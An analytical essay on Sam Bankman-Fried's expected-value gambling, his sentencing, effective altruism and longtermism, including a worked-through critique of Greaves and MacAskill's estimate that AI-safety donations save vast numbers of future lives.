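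Ellison told the court that Bankman-Fried's views had also made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time", as Katersky (2023) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*. When she started at Alameda, she would not have believed that she would send lenders false balance sheets, according to Weiss (2023) in *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*. Her plea deal gave her a reason to present herself as under his influence, but the interview with Cowen supports her testimony, at least on risk.

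### What the judge said about risk

At the sentencing in March 2024, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, told Judge Lewis Kaplan that his client acted without malice: "He makes decisions with math in his head." White reports in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* that the prosecutor Nick Roos called this troubling, because it meant that if Bankman-Fried "thought the mathematics would justify it, he would do it again". Prosecutors had already argued in their memorandum that although the law does not "punish particular moral codes", his beliefs made him likely to reoffend.

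Kaplan took their side. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that he cited Ellison's story about the coin and called that way of thinking "a leitmotif" of his judgment of the whole case. Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* quotes him describing a man who would flip a coin on "the continued existence of life and civilization on Earth" if the odds were very slightly in his favour. His version is closer to Cowen's bet than to Ellison's, and it omits the prize, which was the only reason to flip.

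Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried had weighed the consequences of getting caught, "discounted by probability or improbability", against the gain from getting away with it, according to Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*. A criminal with no interest in philosophy could make the same calculation. Fortune (2024) reports that Kaplan rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had meant to act altruistically, and said that he wanted political influence. The judge therefore treated the gambling as a danger to the public without finding that effective altruism had caused the crime.

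He gave Bankman-Fried no credit for the bankruptcy estate's recoveries either. A thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins, he said, doesn't get a shorter sentence for paying it back. Bankman-Fried had written in his Twitter thread that if a bet was right in expected value, "sometimes you win and sometimes you lose". By that standard, a lucky result can't justify a bad bet, so he should have agreed.

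### Whether the reasoning led to the fraud

Lanchester thinks it could have. He imagines Bankman-Fried with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion to give away and a 50 per cent chance of prison and ruin. The expected value is $50 billion, so on Bankman-Fried's principles it would be unethical to refuse the gamble. During the trial, Philanthropy Daily wrote more bluntly that "exactly the type of utilitarian logic" in the coin-flip story had put him in custody.

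MacAskill replied on Twitter soon after the collapse, expressing "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and writing that effective altruism emphasises "integrity, honesty and the respect of common-sense moral constraints". He admitted that he had not heeded concerns that people might misuse his ideas. McBain finds this reply inadequate, because the trouble was predictable once the movement's leaders told people that the best way to do good was to get rich. She has a point, since condemning fraud does little to keep out someone who thinks the rule against it is a mistake.

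Lanchester's sum can also be answered in expected-value terms, because it leaves out the customers' losses and the fortune Bankman-Fried already had. Suppose that in June 2022 he could have repaid the customers, let Alameda fail and kept a stake in FTX worth $20 billion to charity. Suppose also that using the customers' money would save Alameda too, for a total of $25 billion, but that if it failed he would lose everything and the customers would lose $8 billion. These figures are invented and ignore the lenders. On these figures, a risk-neutral altruist should gamble only if he is at least 85 per cent sure of success. Even if he cared nothing for the customers, he would need to be 80 per cent sure.

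Failure did more harm than the donor's argument for risk neutrality assumed. That argument never applied to the money of FTX's customers, whose ordinary savings had diminishing returns. The collapse also hurt the causes Bankman-Fried supported. In *What Sam Bankman-Fried’s downfall means for effective altruism* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, whose biosecurity group had a grant from the Future Fund, says it will set back work on pandemics. An employee of another charity in the movement grants that risk neutrality may make sense in the abstract, but "not when other people are depending on you".

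So an honest calculation of expected value would probably have shown that the bet was a bad one. The weakness of this defence is that Bankman-Fried supplied the probabilities himself, and someone who was 95 per cent sure of success would have gone ahead. He had done something similar with Alameda's missing Ripple. According to Prospect's review of the book, he wanted his colleagues to act as if they still had 80 per cent of it, and they replied that investors would accuse them of fraud. His figure may have been a fair estimate of the coins' expected value, but Alameda didn't have that amount in its accounts. The coins did turn up, on an exchange in South Korea, and he became even surer of his own judgment.

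It is harder to show that Bankman-Fried got his contempt for rules from effective altruism. He was a utilitarian before he met MacAskill, and the colleagues who walked out in 2018 were also effective altruists. The movement gave him a career plan, as well as staff and investors who trusted him. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and the movement's other very large donor, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or "provided a convenient rationalisation". The evidence fits a rationalisation better, though Ellison's account of how she changed sounds more like encouragement, from Bankman-Fried if not from the movement. *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) blames the movement's culture rather than earning to give or longtermism themselves.

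Asterisk's reviewer instead questions whether Bankman-Fried maximised expected value at all. Lewis presents him as a ruthless maximiser in a story from his internship at Jane Street, which capped each intern's losses at $100. Bankman-Fried bet another intern that somebody would lose more than $65 that day, and he would profit from each dollar above that. He then paid other interns $1 apiece to flip coins with him for nearly $100. The first flip made sense, because whoever lost it would be down almost the maximum. But he flipped three more times, which cost him a dollar each time and gained him nothing.

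### Reviewers who looked at the giving

Some reviewers said much more than Szalai about Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy called the book's picture of effective altruism "skeptical and unflattering." Lewis writes that the people around Bankman-Fried cared about humanity but were slow to love actual people, and Szalai says something similar about Bankman-Fried himself. George Lerner, the company psychiatrist, told Lewis that their concern "doesn't really start with people. It starts with suffering." This is less damning than it sounds, because concern about suffering is a good reason to help strangers, for example by buying them mosquito nets.

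The Chronicle also repeats Nishad Singh's complaint that the effective altruists who funded Alameda charged it 50 per cent, like loan sharks, though everyone involved meant to give the money to much the same charities. Asterisk's reviewer answers that hedge fund investors commonly keep about 80 per cent of the profits, so Alameda's backers may have asked for less than usual. The comparison is imperfect because a borrower owes interest even in a bad year, and Lewis doesn't give the terms of the loans.

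The Sydney Morning Herald's *Book review* (2023) concludes that Bankman-Fried was too easily distracted to achieve much as a philanthropist, and more interested in growth than in giving. The second criticism is fair, but his focus on growth also follows from his reasoning. By that reasoning, a donor who expects his company to multiply in value should keep his money in it and give later. If the company fails, the charities get nothing.

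The effect of the money Bankman-Fried did give was hard to judge. He favoured projects to reduce existential risk, and Asterisk's reviewer, who works in that field, points out that nobody could say whether many of them did good or harm, let alone how much. Bankman-Fried said that wasting a quarter of the money would be worth it if this tripled the effect of the rest. The arithmetic is correct, since three-quarters of the money at triple the effect does 2.25 times as much good, but nobody could check whether the effect had tripled. The reviewer admits to having found such loose spending attractive. In May 2022, needing work, the reviewer flew to the Bahamas and within two weeks had a job at a nonprofit that the FTX Foundation funded.

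## Szalai's writing on longtermism

In the Lewis review, Szalai writes almost nothing about why Bankman-Fried wanted to fund such projects. Two other New York Times pieces on the subject are probably hers. The first, *How Sam Bankman-Fried Put Effective Altruism on the Defensive*, came out in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. The second, published on 23 April 2025, is a review of a book that attacks longtermism and other Silicon Valley ideas about the future.

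The Lewis review doesn't refer to the 2022 essay, but it is reasonable to infer that the essay is part of its background. If Szalai wrote the essay, she had written about the movement ten months before she reviewed *Going Infinite*, and she probably left the movement's theory out of the review because Lewis had written a character study. The essay's headline doesn't show what she thought of longtermism, since editors usually write headlines.

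### The argument in MacAskill's book

The best-known case for longtermism at the time was William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022. He argues from three premises: future people matter morally as much as people alive today, there could be enormous numbers of them, and we can affect how their lives go. He compares distance in time to distance in space. If someone carelessly buries poison and it kills a child, the death seems just as bad whether it happens next week or in 200 years.

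MacAskill thinks we can improve the future either by ensuring that civilisation survives or by making it better while it lasts. His main example of the second is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without people campaigning for it. Few critics object to improving the lives of people who will exist anyway, though many doubt that we can predict our effects on them. Ensuring survival is more controversial because it changes how many people will ever exist.

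MacAskill holds that it is a loss if future people who would have good enough lives never exist. Many people disagree. They think a couple who decide against having children do nothing bad to the child they might have had, and that it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create new happy people. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, who reviewed the book for Boston Review, warned that "a moral arithmetic is only as good as its axioms", and MacAskill's view of people who never exist is the most important axiom here.

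The neutral view has a well-known problem. Suppose a woman could have a child now who would suffer from migraines, or wait a few months and have a different child who wouldn't. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then the two options must be equally good, yet waiting is clearly better. A defender can answer that having a child and having none can't be ranked at all, much as some people can't rank a career in law against one in music. That answer is consistent, but makes it hard to explain why human extinction would be a disaster beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time.

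MacAskill's practical advice is cautious. He recommends keeping options open, learning more, avoiding harm, and taking actions that look good under many different assumptions. This advice is hard to reconcile with the way Bankman-Fried ran Alameda.

### Adam Becker's objections

The 2025 review is of *More Everything Forever* by Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist. Becker criticises technology billionaires' plans for space colonies and superhuman AI, and devotes a chapter to effective altruism. He told the Harvard Gazette in *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025) that people should ignore these men, who he said have little expertise in engineering or astrophysics and little besides money to support their claims.

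That is a fair reason to distrust a billionaire's timetable for Mars, but it doesn't count against the philosophers Becker also criticises, whose arguments don't depend on rockets. He argues against them that small changes in a guessed probability can completely change what a longtermist recommends, and that nuclear war and climate change are political problems which better technology won't solve. He also complains that once someone has labelled a threat existential, no lesser threat can outweigh it. The last point is too strong, because a longtermist also has to ask how much good the money would do, and spending it on an existential risk that nobody can reduce would do little.

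According to the Times review, Becker wants readers to worry less about distant galaxies and more about "our own fragile planet and the frail humans around us". The review also cites a claim from the chapter that $100 spent on AI safety saves a trillion future lives.

### How $100 saves a trillion lives

The number comes from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a paper by MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher. They start with a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction within a century. They consider this conservative, since AI researchers in a survey they cite had given a median of 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome. They then suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent the catastrophe in one in a hundred of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives the reduction in risk that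 $1 billion buys:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

In their main estimate, 10²⁴ people (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would live if the catastrophe didn't happen. Multiplying that by one in 100,000 gives 10¹⁹ lives saved for $1 billion. Since $1 billion is ten million times $100, each $100 saves 10¹⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 10¹² lives, or a trillion.

The estimate of 10²⁴ future people is an average over many possible futures, and the few largest account for nearly all of it. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that 10²⁷ people will one day live across the solar system would be enough to produce that average, even if humanity dies out next century in every other case. Greaves and MacAskill know that many readers will reject such futures, so they repeat the calculation with two smaller estimates. For the smallest, they leave out space settlement and digital minds and assume 10 billion people per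 century for a million years, about how long a typical mammal species lasts.

| Estimate | Expected future lives | Lives saved per $1 billion | Lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ | 1 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 10¹³ | 1 million |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 100 |

If mosquito nets save a life for every $4,000 spent, $100 of nets saves a fortieth of a life. Even on the restricted estimate, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good per dollar. So the joke about galaxies leaves out part of the argument, because a longtermist who expects humans never to leave Earth can still prefer AI safety to nets.

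"Saving" is a slightly misleading word for most of these lives. A net protects a child who already exists, whereas most of the trillion are people who would never be born if humanity died out. Someone who thinks it is neutral to create happy people should not count them. But part of the case would remain, because preventing a permanent tyranny, another feared outcome, would improve the lives of people who would be born anyway.

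Greaves and MacAskill offer these figures as rough estimates, and their paper's claim is limited to decisions such as where to give money and which career to choose. Their argument that people *ought* to do what is best for the far future also assumes that this breaks no serious moral constraint. Stealing from customers to fund AI safety would break one, so the paper doesn't support what Bankman-Fried did, whatever he may have taken from the movement's other writings.

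### How long the future lasts

The restricted estimate looks modest compared with the others, but it still requires humanity to survive for 10,000 centuries. Becker takes up an objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. Many longtermists believe this century is exceptionally dangerous. Toby Ord, who coined the word "longtermism" with MacAskill, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If later centuries are just as dangerous, humanity can't expect a long future.

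If the risk stays at one in six per century and humanity survives this one, it can expect about five more. At 10 billion people per century, that is 50 billion lives. Spending a billion dollars to cut this century's risk by one in 100,000 would then save 500,000 lives, or one for every $2,000. That is still about half the cost per life of mosquito nets, but a small error in the other guesses would make nets the better choice.

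The huge numbers therefore depend on the danger being temporary. A species that lasts another 10,000 centuries must face an average risk of roughly one in 10,000 per century, which is far below Ord's figure for this century. Longtermists argue that the risk might fall that far if people spread to other planets, so that no single disaster would kill everyone, or if well-designed AI detected new threats and stopped them. Thorstad finds this speculative, and he is right that there is very little evidence for it.

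But a longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Even a 1 per cent chance of the million-year future adds 1 per cent of 10¹⁴ lives, or a trillion, in expectation. The same $1 billion would save an expected ten million of them, one for every $100, so AI safety would again be about 40 times better than nets. Almost all of that advantage now comes from a future that the donor thinks is 99 per cent likely not to happen.

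### The dispute over tiny probabilities

Many people find it absurd to base decisions on such unlikely outcomes. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, donating $100 has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe, while spending it on nets has about a one-in-forty chance of saving a child.

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who did much of the early work on existential risk, illustrated the problem in a 2009 dialogue called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over. The man thinks the chance of this is almost zero, so the mugger raises the offer until handing over the wallet has positive expected value. A man who always maximises expected value then has to pay.

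Greaves and MacAskill take this objection seriously. One of their replies is that the probabilities are not so small when society acts as a whole. People wear seat belts on a ten-mile drive, although their chance of dying on it is only about one in ten million. The one-in-100,000 reduction that $1 billion buys is a hundred times larger.

This is a good reply on behalf of a government or a large foundation. It would be strange to tell a foundation to spend $1 billion on AI safety but tell ten million people not to give $100 each to the same project, when the money and the results would be identical. So the reply seems to hold for the person with $100 too, even though their one in a trillion chance is far smaller than any risk that people wear seat belts for. The example is also a problem for anyone who wants to ignore every probability below some cut-off, because whether a donation passes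 the test depends on how many people share the cost.

Some philosophers go further and accept that a large enough prize can justify a bet at any odds, a view known as fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). The simplest argument for it uses a series of small trades. Most people would give up the certainty of saving one life for a 99 per cent chance of saving ten. They would probably then accept odds 1 per cent worse than those to save a hundred, and so on. After 2,000 such trades, they would have about two chances in a billion of saving a number of lives written as a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros.

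Anyone who thinks this result is terrible has to refuse one of the trades, even though it makes the odds only slightly worse and the prize ten times larger. It is hard to say which trade to refuse. But most people are more certain that the last bet is bad than that the rule behind it is right, and they can reasonably reject the rule without knowing exactly where it goes wrong. Cowen's double-or-nothing game put Bankman-Fried in a similar position.

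A more practical objection to the trillion lives is that nobody can observe a one-in-a-trillion change in the chance of a catastrophe, so nobody can check whether a particular $100 reduced the risk or increased it. With mosquito nets, researchers can at least compare villages that received them with villages that didn't. A grant for safety research might also help a company build dangerous systems sooner. If so, the same multiplication gives a trillion lives lost. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is for well-chosen spending, so a donor who uses it has to assume he chose well.

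### Comparing the articles

If Szalai wrote the 2025 review, it repeats a concern from her review of Lewis's book. In 2023 she wrote that Bankman-Fried cared about "humanity" but little about individual humans, and the 2025 review's phrase about "frail humans around us" makes a similar contrast. Read literally, though, the phrase would also count against buying nets for children in Malawi, who live far from most readers of The New York Times. Effective altruists were sending money to distant strangers long before most of them took an interest in the far future, and the contrast is a fairer criticism of longtermism than of that earlier work.

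In both reviews, Szalai is also suspicious of grand aims that make rich men look good. Her example in 2023 was the "infinity dollars" that Bankman-Fried wanted for existential risks, and in 2025 it was a class of billionaires with plans for the species. The suspicion is reasonable, because a man who already wants to build AI or rockets has an obvious interest in a theory that makes this the most important kind of charity. But his interest doesn't make the theory false or change the result of its calculations.

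The differences are larger. Szalai's main complaint in 2023 was that Lewis believed his subject too readily, a complaint that does not apply to Becker. Only the 2025 review gives a longtermist calculation. It also appeared eighteen months after the Lewis review, when the trial was over and Bankman-Fried was in prison, so it is weak evidence of what she thought about longtermism in October 2023.
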